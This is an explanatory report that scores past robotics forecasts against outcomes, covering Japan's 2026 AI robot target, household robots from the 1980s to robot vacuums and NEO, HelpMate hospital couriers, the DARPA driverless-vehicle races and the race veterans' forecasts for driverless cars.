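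The target of 10 million covers 18 fields, from shipbuilding and farming to policing and defence. The annex to the strategy gives separate figures for some of them:

| Field | 2030 | 2040 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million | 30% |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 35% |

Growth at these rates is plausible for a new product, but few products sustain it for ten years. By comparison, Japan had about 300,000 industrial robots in 2012, after decades as the world leader. According to the annex, its figures depend on full use of the necessary policy resources, so officials could blame any shortfall on the budget. The roadmaps for two of the 18 fields, medicine and food, were not yet available when the annex came out, so it is hard to see how the fields add up to 10 million.

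Japan's AI Robotics Strategy (2026) commits the government to tracking progress in each field but does not state how robots will be counted. It is also unclear whether the target of 10 million means robots working in 2040 or all those delivered by then. If deliveries grew by a third every year and a robot lasted five years, about a quarter of the 10 million delivered would have worn out by 2040. The strategy excludes driverless cars and drones and concentrates on robots that can do several kinds of work, but it sets no minimum for how many tasks a robot must do or how autonomous it must be, so a wheeled tray that carries plates in a restaurant might or might not count. The government also reserves the right to revise the roadmaps, so a fair assessment in 2040 will have to use the 2026 wording.

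The strategy also includes a smaller, easier-to-check promise that an open-source test version of a Japanese robot foundation model will be available around June 2027. A robot foundation model is a general AI model that developers can adapt to different robots.

The government is more candid in the new strategy than in earlier ones about past results and the technology. It acknowledges that the 2015 and 2019 plans produced trials and early examples but less mass production and continued use than expected, partly because demand was too small for manufacturers to invest. The strategy focuses on patrolling, inspecting and moving things until about 2030, and leaves delicate finger work for later. Funding is also far larger than the 5 billion yen total for the Humanoid Robotics Project. Ticong (2026), in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, reports a project worth 380 billion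 yen this fiscal year, with government support that could reach 1 trillion yen over five years.

In July, the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, repeated the target of 10 million robots. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported this and added that the use and performance of AI robots in real life remained limited.

Housework is not one of the 18 fields. The strategy expresses hope that robots will eventually spread from those fields to housework, but it gives no date for a robot in the home.

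## Hospital couriers, robot vacuums and the market for household robots

Companies have been selling robots for the home since the early 1980s, long before Korea and Japan set targets for them. A sale is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because a customer has to decide that the machine is worth the money. But it doesn't prove that the robot does housework, since people also buy robots to study or play with.

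### Fredkin's trillion-dollar market

Edward Fredkin, who directed Project MAC, a computing laboratory at MIT, made an early forecast of very large sales of household robots at a workshop in March 1975. He said a useful and economical household robot "could be made almost immediately". According to the text of his talk in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, the robot would begin with floors. Its owner would attach a handle and vacuum a room with it, and the robot would later repeat roughly the same path alone. In time it would pick up socks and towels, and at night it would watch for fires and bark at burglars. Fredkin thought making beds would be fairly easy, but setting the table and washing dishes would be harder.

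He estimated that a company planning to make about 250,000 robots could build them for $25,000 each, or about $150,000 in today's money. He predicted that about a million people would buy one, because it would cost less than a domestic servant. The price might eventually fall to $10,000, and sales over 30 years would exceed a trillion dollars.

| Fredkin's claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
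|---|---|---|---|
| A useful, economical robot that cleans floors | "Almost immediately", or 1980 on a generous reading | Roomba, 2002 | 22 years, too early |
| The robot also picks up socks and towels | No date | A vacuum with a small arm, 2025 | No score |
| A million buyers at $25,000 | No date | Not at anything like that price | No score |
| More than a trillion dollars in sales | 2005 | Not yet | At least 21 years, too early |

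iRobot sold its millionth Roomba in 2004, so Fredkin had the number of customers about right. But a Roomba sold for about $200, while Fredkin's price of $25,000 had become about $88,000 with inflation, more than 400 times as much. He had compared the robot's price with a servant's wages, but a servant does much more than clean floors.

At an average of $400 each, the about 34 million consumer robots sold in 2025 would have brought in about $14 billion. At that rate, sales would take more than 70 years to add up to the trillion dollars.

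At the same workshop, Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute said he expected computers to converse in a respectable part of ordinary language, including the word "I", in 50 to 100 years. ChatGPT did this in 2022, three years before his earliest date. The other speaker's forecast for housework was decades too optimistic.

### The home robots of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, several small American companies tried to repeat the success of the home computer with robots. *Personal robots* (McComb, 1983) compared their machines. Androbot, backed by Atari's founder, Nolan Bushnell, offered Topo for $495, a wheeled robot that needed a nearby home computer to steer it.

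The electronics company Heathkit sold the HERO 1 robot for $2,500, or $1,500 as a kit. It had an arm that could lift a pound, and an owner could program it to fetch a Coke or a 7-Up. It told the words apart by counting syllables, so it also fetched a 7-Up when someone asked for Mountain Dew. RB Robot's $1,495 RB5X bounced around a room, followed white tape to its charger and could carry a vacuum attachment.

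People in the business expected very fast growth. In April 1984 the consultant J. M. Cabet estimated that there were 4,000 robots in American homes and forecast 4 to 5 million by 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house*. A month later, the Monitor's *Personal robots* quoted Joseph Bosworth, who ran RB Robot, as predicting that people would be able to buy a domestic robot at Sears in six years. There was already reason to doubt these dates, since the same article reported that even these modest machines had taken ten times the money and effort that pioneers had expected.

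Makers disagreed about what the robots were for. At the first personal robot congress, in Albuquerque that April, visitors kept asking "What does it do?", according to John Billingsley's *A report on the First International Robotics Congress, Albuquerque, 1984*. Joseph Engelberger, who had built up the industrial robot business, insisted that a robot had to be useful. Bushnell answered that "Fun sells" and looked forward to a robot market four to six times the size of the computer market.

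Robots did not sell in large numbers, whether they were useful or amusing. *Robotic, But Lovable* (Ohno, 2018) gives sales of 14,000 for HERO 1, 800 for RB5X and 120 for the first Topo, of which Androbot had made 650. *Atari Explorer* puts Topo's sales at about a thousand. The collectors' page *Heathkit Hero Robots* lists sales of another 4,000 for the smaller HERO Jr and 3,000 for the HERO 2000. Even with the higher figure for Topo, these companies sold only about 23,000 robots, less than 1% of Cabet's forecast. Androbot had projected sales of $25 million in 1984, but it closed before it could deliver B.O.B., its $2,995 model with onboard computers.

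HERO did best because Heathkit sold it for something it could do, teaching electronics and robotics. Bosworth admitted that RB5X had "a mature distribution scheme for an immature product". RB5X's 80 to 90 dealers sold an average of about ten robots each.

The most advanced machine, Arctec's Gemini, sold worst. Launched in 1985, it stored a map of the home, recharged itself and obeyed spoken commands. Arctec needed to sell 300 in the first year to break even but sold about 60 in all, despite cutting the price from $8,995 to $6,995. Michael Fowler, one of its engineers, recalled that people scoffed at the robot's features because they wanted one that could wash dishes, clothes and windows.

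Bushnell's idea of a lovable robot had some promise. Sony sold about 150,000 of its AIBO robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, although the first model cost around $2,500. But AIBO was a pet, so its sales were little help in predicting when a robot would do the washing.

### HelpMate in the hospital corridor

Engelberger followed his own advice and looked for a simple job that somebody already paid people to do. The company he founded in 1984, later called HelpMate Robotics, built a robot that carried meals, medicines and records around hospitals. The robot weighed about 600 pounds, and because it had no arms, staff loaded and unloaded it.

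The early version found its way as follows:

1. A worker typed in a destination, and the robot chose a route from a stored map of the hospital, as Engelberger explained in Relias Media's *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals*.
2. As it drove, a vision system looked up at the ceiling lights. Their positions were fixed, so the robot could use them to work out which way it was facing and where it was in the corridor, according to King and colleagues, who described its work at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut.
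3. Two infrared lamps, 6 and 18 inches above the floor, threw flat sheets of light ahead of it. An obstacle showed up as a bright stripe, and the stripe's height in the camera picture depended on how far away the obstacle was. NASA, which helped to fund the company, gives the range as about eight feet.
4. If a trolley stood in the way, the robot plotted a course around it. Sonar helped it in crowded corridors.
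5. It called the elevator by radio, so it never had to press a button.

A later version replaced the lamps and camera with a laser scanner, which widened its view from 60 to 180 degrees.

Hospitals suited this method because doors, lights and elevators stay where they are, and a stuck robot usually has someone nearby to help it. *HelpMate Robotics, Inc*, a review of a federal grant to the company, gives the robot's price as $110,000. Most hospitals rented instead, for $4 to $6 an hour, or about $25,000 a year for a robot that worked 100 hours a week. By the late 1990s, about 100 hospitals in the United States and Canada had around 150 of the robots. One pharmacy director reported saving about $10,000 a year per robot after rent.

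HelpMate therefore did useful work at a price customers accepted, which none of the home robots had managed. Its maker raised $6 million from investors in 1996 but still struggled. A second share offering failed, and by the end of 1997 the company had only 14 employees. Pyxis, a supplier of hospital equipment, bought its assets in 1999. NASA counted nearly 100 units sold to American hospitals by 2003, fewer than the earlier figure, perhaps because it left out rented machines and those in Canada.

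Other companies took up the idea. Aethon's TUG was working in more than 100 American hospitals by the mid-2010s, and Diligent Robotics had about 100 of its one-armed Moxi robots in hospitals by early 2026. Companies worldwide sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to an International Federation of Robotics (IFR) announcement published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). That is nearly 800 times HelpMate's North American fleet, though most of these robots work outside hospitals.

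Engelberger also wanted a two-armed robot to look after old people at home. In 2003 he told BusinessWeek that most of the technology was ready, and that with the right partner he could prove it in 14 months for about $700,000. The robot would rent for $600 a month and cost $1.25 an hour to run, while a human carer cost about $15 an hour. In Robohub's *Passion for utility drove Engelberger’s vision for robotics* (2015), Frank Tobe writes that he later offered Engelberger the money. Engelberger refused because he wanted a large company that could also manufacture and market the robot.

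No such partner came forward, so the forecast was never strictly tested, but it was almost certainly too optimistic. Engelberger reasonably argued that getting around an apartment was easier than getting around a hospital, but HelpMate had never had to pick anything up. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists only 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024.

### How the Roomba cleaned without a map

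iRobot, founded in 1990 by engineers from MIT, put the Roomba on sale in 2002 for about $200. It was a low disc with brushes, a bumper and very little computing power. The owner pressed a button for a small, medium or large room, which set the cleaning time. The robot began in a spiral. When it hit something, it followed the edge for a while or turned and set off across the room in a new direction. Sensors facing the floor kept it from falling down stairs.

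A machine that wanders like this cleans some places several times, but it eventually reaches almost everywhere. If its path is close to random, the share of the floor it misses is about *e*<sup>−k</sup>, where *k* is the area it has swept, counting repeats, divided by the area of the room. It misses 37% of the floor after sweeping an area equal to the whole room, 5% after three times that area, and less than 1% after five times.

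A robot that cleans a strip 17 cm wide at 30 cm a second sweeps about 3 square metres a minute. In a 15-square-metre room, a perfect route would take 5 minutes, and a random one would take about 25 minutes to cover more than 99% of the floor. Corners and chair legs make a real room harder. Since the owner doesn't have to stand there for the extra 20 minutes, leaving out the map saved a good deal of money with almost no inconvenience.

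Vacuuming was also a good choice of chore. A floor is flat, and the robot needs no hands. It can miss 5% of the carpet and still be useful, because it will probably collect that dust the next day, whereas a robot that dropped one plate in twenty would be intolerable.

The Roomba improved on the earlier RB5X more through better vacuum parts and a lower price than through greater intelligence. In 1984, RB5X's maker had a prototype that vacuumed with a similar bouncing method, but thought it didn't work well enough to sell and blamed the vacuum cleaner, not the robot. RB5X would also have cost about $2,700 in 2002 dollars, thirteen times as much as a Roomba.

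According to Ohno, the Roomba first mapped homes in 2015, four years after Samsung sold a vacuum like the smarter one Moravec had forecast. Crowe (2015) reported in *13% of US Households to Own Consumer Robots by 2020* that iRobot had sold more than 14 million Roombas by December 2015. The company's count of all its home robots later passed 50 million.

### iRobot goes bankrupt in a growing market

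The success of robot vacuums did not save iRobot, the company that had made them popular. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) gives several reasons. iRobot kept navigating with cameras after competitors had moved to lidar, which measures distances with a laser and works more consistently in poor light. It also charged high prices while Chinese companies sold better-equipped machines for less. Then debt and new American tariffs raised its costs, and Amazon's plan to buy it, announced in 2022, collapsed.

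According to IDC (2025), iRobot ranked fifth by early 2025 with 9.3% of the world market, less than half the share of the market leader, the Chinese company Roborock. iRobot filed for bankruptcy that December. Bloomberg's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported that shareholders would lose their entire investment. In January 2026 iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its robots and had lent it money, now owned all of it.

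iRobot's bankruptcy does not suggest that the forecasts of a large market for robot vacuums were wrong, because worldwide shipments were growing by almost 19% a year when the company failed. Androbot, by contrast, failed because few people wanted its robots.

### Sales forecasts and later counts

In 2004 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which then published robot statistics with the IFR, counted about 607,000 household robots in use at the end of 2003, mostly vacuums and lawn mowers. It forecast 4.1 million by the end of 2007. According to later IFR figures, companies had sold about 3.4 million in total by then and 4.4 million a year later, so the forecast was about a year too early.

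The IFR sometimes underestimated sales. In 2009 it forecast sales of 4.8 million household robots between 2009 and 2012, but its later counts for those four years add up to about 6 million.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabet: 4 to 5 million robots in American homes | 1984 | 1990 | About 2015, counting vacuums | 25 years, too early |
| Bosworth: a domestic robot in ordinary shops | 1984 | 1990 | 2002, if a vacuum counts | 12 years, too early |
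| UN and IFR: 4.1 million household robots | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | 1 year, too early |
| Future Horizons: 10 million intelligent home robots that assist the elderly | 2004 | 2010 | Not yet | At least 16 years, too early |
| IFR: 4.8 million household robots sold in four years | 2009 | 2012 | About 6 million | Too low |
| Juniper Research: more than one in ten American households has a robot | 2015 | 2020 | Probably correct | None |

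The successful forecasts extrapolated from sales of products that people were already buying. The market-research firm Future Horizons did this too, but it assumed that a new kind of machine would also appear that could help old people at home. Bugmann (2005), in *The what and when of service robotics*, noted at the time that researchers were still debating what this machine would do.

Comparisons between years are rough because the IFR relies on the companies that answer its survey, and it strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. It first reported 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024. A year later it reported 34.2 million for 2025, a rise of 37%, which implies 25 million for 2024. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) supports the general size of the market with a separate count of 32.7 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025, about 24 million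 of them vacuums.

General-purpose robots sell in far smaller numbers. The IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, excluding consumer models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Companies sold nearly 5,000 consumer robots for every such humanoid.

### Bill Gates's article and the PR2

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, published *A Robot in Every Home* in Scientific American in January 2007. He compared robotics with the computer business of the mid-1970s, when he co-founded Microsoft. Robotics had impressive machines and keen hobbyists but no common standards, so every team had to write its software from scratch. Gates thought common tools would help robots spread, as they had helped personal computers, and he described Microsoft's own tools for programming robots.

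He conceded that nobody could say when, or even whether, the industry would take off, so his article contains little that can be checked apart from other people's forecasts. The IFR, for example, expected that by 2008 another seven million personal robots, including toys, would join the two million already in use. The total reached about seven million rather than the nine million this implied.

Willow Garage, a company in Menlo Park, California, tested Gates's diagnosis fairly well. It developed ROS, a free set of software tools that different robots could share, and in 2010 it began selling the PR2, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The PR2 usually sold for $400,000, but Willow Garage lent eleven to research groups so that they could build on one another's programs.

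ROS became a standard tool in laboratories and many companies, so Gates was right that robotics needed shared software. But ROS did not produce a household robot. In 2010 researchers at Berkeley had a PR2 fold 50 towels it had not handled before. It succeeded every time, but took about 25 minutes per towel. Willow Garage sold only a few dozen robots and wound down in 2013 and 2014.

### Price, ability or demand?

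Price alone does not explain why single-task robots sold in the millions and general-purpose ones did not.

| Robot | Launch price | In 2026 dollars | Approximate number sold or rented | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO 1, 1982 | $2,500 | $8,500 | 14,000 | Teaching |
| Gemini, 1985 | $8,995 | $28,000 | 60 | Entertainment and tutoring at home |
| HelpMate, 1990s | $110,000 | $225,000 | 150 | Hospital deliveries |
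| Roomba, 2002 | $200 | $370 | Tens of millions | Vacuuming |
| PR2, 2010 | $400,000 | $600,000 | A few dozen | Research |

HelpMate cost about eight times as much as Gemini after inflation, yet customers bought or rented more than twice as many. Hospitals have larger budgets than families, but they also got useful work for the money. Bugmann argued in 2005 that if price were the only obstacle, a few millionaires would already have bought household robots. They had not, he said, because the prototypes did nothing useful.

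Even when a robot works, its price limits how many people can buy it. A PR2's price, spread over five years, came to $80,000 a year, more than the cost of a full-time housekeeper, so it would not have sold in the millions even if it had folded towels quickly. A Roomba priced at $2,700 would also have remained a luxury.

Weak demand is the least convincing explanation. The people who scoffed at Gemini wanted help with dishes and laundry. Twenty years later, the women Bugmann asked wanted a robot to hang up washing, iron and sort the clothes on children's floors. These answers were informal, and people may not pay for everything they say they want, but many households already pay cleaners to do these jobs.

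The gap exists mostly because robots could not do housework on their own. Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger, who later ran Willow Garage's personal robotics programme, had built a prototype called the PR1 at Stanford. In 2008 it tidied a living room while a person controlled it remotely. Its arms could do the job, at least slowly, but no program could replace the operator.

NEO, 1X's household humanoid, further weakens the price argument. It costs either $20,000, which is about an eighth of Fredkin's price after inflation, or $499 a month, which is less than Engelberger's $600 in 2003. In July 2026, however, Vargas wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Its reliance on remote operators has also raised concerns about customer privacy, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry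 powód* (2026).

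## The desert and city races for driverless vehicles, 2004 to 2007

In each of DARPA's three races for driverless vehicles, every vehicle had the same course and time limit. Nobody could steer a vehicle after the start, so it was clear that no remote operator was driving. A customer who buys a home robot, by contrast, may not know how much of its work a remote operator does. DARPA later used the contest format for humanoid robots.

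### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

The races grew out of the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (U.S. Congress, 2000), which set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015.

The law's target covered only vehicles that the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, a large programme to re-equip its forces, and remote-controlled vehicles counted towards it. People often overstate the law as a demand for vehicles that drive themselves, as Nextgov's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) did.

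The armed forces missed Congress's target. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, which left almost no vehicles to which the law's fraction could apply, and in 2015 the Army's tanks and troop carriers still had crews. Congress had not meant the target to cover the thousands of small remote-controlled robots that the Army had for bomb disposal.

According to *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), the consensus among specialists by 2002 was that existing research programmes could not deliver driverless-vehicle technology in time. DARPA organized the races to bring in new people and ideas.

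### The rules and the results

Most of the figures for the desert races come from a report to Congress by DARPA (2006).

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 53 miles in a mock city |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6 |
| Best result | About 7 miles | 6 h 54 min, Stanford | About 4 h 10 min, Carnegie Mellon |
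| Prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

To win in the desert, a vehicle had to finish within ten hours. In 2005 DARPA kept the exact route secret until two hours before the start, then gave each team a list of 2,935 points with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Staff followed each vehicle by car and could stop it by radio. If one vehicle caught up with another, officials paused the slower one, so none had to overtake a moving vehicle.

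The rules banned human help while the vehicles were driving but allowed it during preparation. Carnegie Mellon's team used the two hours of preparation time to check and adjust the route by hand, while Stanford's software prepared the route in about 20 seconds.

In 2004 the best vehicle was Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, a converted Humvee, which took a hairpin turn too fast after about seven miles. Another vehicle hit a fence, one went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some did not move. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reported that only 13 vehicles set off.

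DARPA's races were a harder test than Navlab V's drive across the United States in 1995, so this result was not necessarily a step backwards. Navlab V drove on paved roads, and a person took over whenever it could not cope. DARPA eliminated a vehicle the first time it needed help.

### How Stanley found drivable ground

Stanford won in 2005 with Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and computers in the back. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, explain how it worked:

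1. The software estimated the car's position, speed and tilt 100 times a second from GPS, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels.
2. Five laser range finders, tilted at different angles, swept the ground ahead and took 181 distance readings per sweep. A program placed the readings on a grid. Where two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 cm, it marked an obstacle. Squares with only level readings were drivable, and squares without readings were unknown.
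3. The program then had to avoid marking obstacles that did not exist. If the estimated tilt is wrong by half a degree, a point 30 metres away appears about 26 cm too high or too low, so flat ground can look like a wall. In one set of test data, the simple rule marked 12.6% of good ground as obstacles. The error grew with the time between two readings, so the team made the program allow for more error when more time had passed. To tune the program, a person drove the car over clear ground only, which gave it examples of safe terrain. The share of false obstacles fell to 0.002%.
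4. A camera looked farther ahead. The laser map reached about 22 metres, enough for 25 mph, but the team thought Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. The program took a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be clear, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, and learned its colours. It then searched the picture for connected ground of similar colours, often as far as 70 metres away. It kept relearning, and adapted from pavement to grass in under a second.
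5. Ten times a second, a planning program compared possible paths and chose the one with the lowest cost. Obstacles and the edges of the permitted corridor added to the cost. So did distance from the middle of the road, because rocks and fence posts usually stand at the sides.
6. The car drove at the lowest of several speed limits. These included DARPA's limit, a limit for bends, 10 mph when GPS failed, and 25 mph when the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres. After a hard bump the car slowed down at once and sped up again gradually. The team set the acceptable shock and the rate of recovery by recording a human driver.

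The camera affected only Stanley's speed. Grass differs in colour from a road but may be safe to drive on, so a change of colour was a better reason to slow down than to swerve. The team estimated that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes without the camera, in which case it might have lost to Sandstorm.

The lasers also removed the problem with shadows that had made the Stanford Cart fail, because a laser measures shape directly and supplies its own light. The camera still depended on sunlight, but the lasers continually gave it current examples of what the road looked like.

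Early in Stanley's winning run, the laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds, and the late readings put imaginary obstacles on the map. The car swerved noticeably four times, including once onto the bank beside the road and once on an open lake bed with nothing to avoid. The team judged that the car was never in danger, which is fair for an empty desert, but the same swerve on a road with oncoming traffic could have killed someone.

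### From seven miles to five finishers

Most of the progress was in software and testing rather than in the vehicles, since DARPA had told the teams before both races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the course. In December 2004, Stanford measured an average of about 1 mile between failures that forced a person to take over. By July 2005, the average was 20 miles. If failures came at random, a car with that average would still have had only about one chance in 700 of completing 132 miles. Stanley then drove its last 418 test miles before the qualifying event without such a failure.

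DARPA also chose the starters more carefully. It watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and ran eight days of qualifying trials.

The course layout probably helped too. The 2005 race began on a dry lake bed and reached its hardest mountain pass only near the end, while the 2004 course reached difficult mountain roads within the first few miles. A vehicle of the same quality would therefore have gone farther in 2005, so the jump from 7 miles to 132 somewhat exaggerates the progress.

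Eighteen of the 23 starters did not finish, and the median distance was 26 miles. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax from the manufacturer Oshkosh, had to stop at sunset. It spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day. At its average speed of 10.2 mph, the course took about 13 hours of driving, well over the time limit.

### Traffic, junctions and parking

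Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic. In the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, traffic was the main problem. DARPA held it on the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, where the finalists shared the road with each other and with human-driven cars. The robots had to take turns at junctions, merge, pass stopped cars, turn round at roadblocks and park. A team of 150 officials with copies of the California Driver Handbook judged the robots, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

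Carnegie Mellon won with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe. Urmson and colleagues divided its planning into three layers. The top layer chose the route, for example by working out whether a U-turn would be quicker than a longer way round. The middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction. The bottom layer generated possible paths, some smooth and some with a sharp initial turn, checked each against fixed and moving obstacles, and picked the best. Sensors above the front doors could swivel to point down side roads.

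The race had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. The weather was dry, DARPA supplied a map of the roads, and Boss drove at no more than 30 mph. These conditions affected how teams built their cars. Boss relied mainly on lasers and radar, because its builders valued direct measurements of distance and speed over the richer pictures from cameras. Lasers and radar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red, so Boss would have needed another way to do this to drive through an ordinary town.

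A giant video screen near the start interfered with Boss's GPS, and the car could not leave until the organizers switched the screen off. TerraMax headed for a building, and DARPA stopped it just in time.

The most instructive accident involved Talos, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Skynet, from Cornell University. Skynet was moving forward in short bursts when Talos drove past and cut back in too early. The two cars collided at low speed, but both went on to finish. In a joint analysis, engineers from both teams explained that Talos's software had not recognized the slow car as a moving vehicle, so it did not predict that Skynet would pull forward. A human driver would probably have seen a confused motorist and kept away.

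### What people expected

The organizers' clearest error before the first race was about interest. DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen teams, and more than 100 applied.

After that race, DARPA and senior military officials correctly concluded that the field was ready for rapid progress, and the Pentagon doubled the prize. No vehicle had completed more than 5% of the course, which was good reason to doubt that anyone would finish soon. But a forecast based on the best run, seven miles, would have put the first finish far too late.

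People were cautious again before the Urban Challenge. David Stavens, one of Stanford's lead developers, told Nextgov that the race would be "exponentially more difficult" than the desert, mainly because of moving obstacles and unreliable GPS. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said nobody knew in advance what the vehicles could do. Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) predicted more difficulties than before.

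Six of the eleven starters finished the 2007 city race, compared with five of 23 in the 2005 desert race. Part of this difference comes from stricter selection of starters in 2007. Among teams that reached the qualifying trials, the share that finished still rose from 12% in 2005 to about 17% in 2007, even though the city race was harder.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle to do. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that could replace the driver's judgement. Three years later, robots made such turns in DARPA's qualifying trials.

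| Forecast or target | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | Programme cancelled in 2009 | Missed |
| Specialists: existing research will not meet that target | 2002 | 2015 | It did not | Correct |
| Stanford: complete the 2005 course in under 10 hours | 2005 | 2005 | 6 h 54 min | Met |
| Levy and Murnane: hard to imagine rules for a left turn across traffic | 2004 | No date | Done on a closed course in 2007 | Too pessimistic, but no error in years |

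Levy and Murnane were wrong about the left turn, but they had a point about judgement. The robots made the turn in front of professional drivers who knew it was a test. On a public road, a driver may wave another car through, speed up to close a gap or look at a phone. Talos misread even a car that was only moving slowly.

### Fifty-three miles and seventy million

A race can prove that a task is possible, but it is weak evidence of how rarely a car fails. If a car drives some distance without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that it averages at least a third of that distance between failures. Boss made some mistakes but completed its 53 miles, so the race supports only a minimum average of about 18 miles between failures that would end its run. Even Stanley's 418 test miles and 132 race miles together support a minimum average of only about 180 miles.

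Human drivers set a much higher standard. About 43,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, but Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there was one death for every 70 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a driverless car was at least as safe, its makers would have needed about 210 million miles without a death. A thousand cars, driving day and night at Boss's average speed of about 13 mph, would take almost two years to cover that distance. Several of the entrants soon began forecasting when the public would ride in such cars, although no vehicle had driven more than 132 miles in any of the three races.

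## What the race veterans forecast for driverless cars

Google hired several engineers from DARPA's races. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team built Stanley, started the company's driverless car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that built Boss, joined it, as did Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the first race. Between 2005 and 2015, these veterans and the companies behind them predicted dates for driverless cars, but the dates were often for different events.

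### Four events that people call "driverless cars"

The first event is a car driving itself somewhere. By the autumn of 2010 Google's cars had completed ten difficult routes of about 100 miles each, with a person at the wheel ready to take over. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel.

The second is a public service without a driver. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and in October 2020 it opened driverless taxis to anyone in part of the Phoenix area. A smaller group of customers had already taken such rides after agreeing not to talk about them.

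Waymo now provides more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October. The company wants 8,000 by the end of this year, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026), so it would have to double the fleet in about ten weeks.

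The service is also concentrated in a few places. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 each in Houston and Orlando. Service in some cities began with a limited group of riders. Waymo announced only in October, in *From the road* (2026), that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

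Other companies run driverless taxis too. Tesla started in 2025 on a much smaller scale. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

The third event, a driverless car on sale, has happened only in a very limited form. In March 2021 Honda began leasing about 100 cars in Japan that let the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz began selling a similar system in Germany in May 2022. It worked only on motorways, in traffic slower than 60 km/h, and with the driver ready to take over. No carmaker sells a car that can travel on every road without a driver.

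The fourth, driverless cars covering most of the miles that people drive, is very far off. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at about 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive roughly 825 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. If its mileage doubled every year, it would take 13 years to reach half of today's total. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last quarter had no rider aboard, so counting only miles with a passenger would add about another year.

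### Thrun's forecasts

NOVA's *Cars That Drive Themselves*, an interview from the months before the 2005 race, presents Thrun as confident that the race would begin a new era of self-driving vehicles. His dates, however, were fairly cautious. He told CNNMoney (2007) in February that "it might take 20 years", comparing the change to carrying huge numbers of people across the Atlantic by air. Later that year he gave 25 years, according to Autocar's *Robot cars "here by 2030"*.

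It isn't clear which event he meant. If he meant a taxi service in some cities, the dates of 2027 and 2032 were 7 and 12 years too late. The comparison with air travel suggests he meant mass use. In that case 2027, which is next year, will almost certainly be too early.

Thrun also gave Autocar a forecast that is much easier to check. He said a car could drive 100 miles before needing human assistance. He expected this to rise to about 1,000 miles by 2010, and a car to go a million miles "before any kind of incident would occur" by 2020.

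These figures imply exponential progress at a nearly steady pace, with a tenfold gain in three years and then a thousandfold gain in ten. In California's records, Google's test drivers took over about once every 1,240 miles in the fourteen months to November 2015, and Waymo's about once every 30,000 miles in 2020. By that measure, the first milestone came about five years late. From 2007 to 2020 the distance grew about 300-fold, or tenfold about every five years, and at that pace it would reach a million miles around 2028. The comparison is rough because companies decided which takeovers to report and tested on harder streets as their cars improved.

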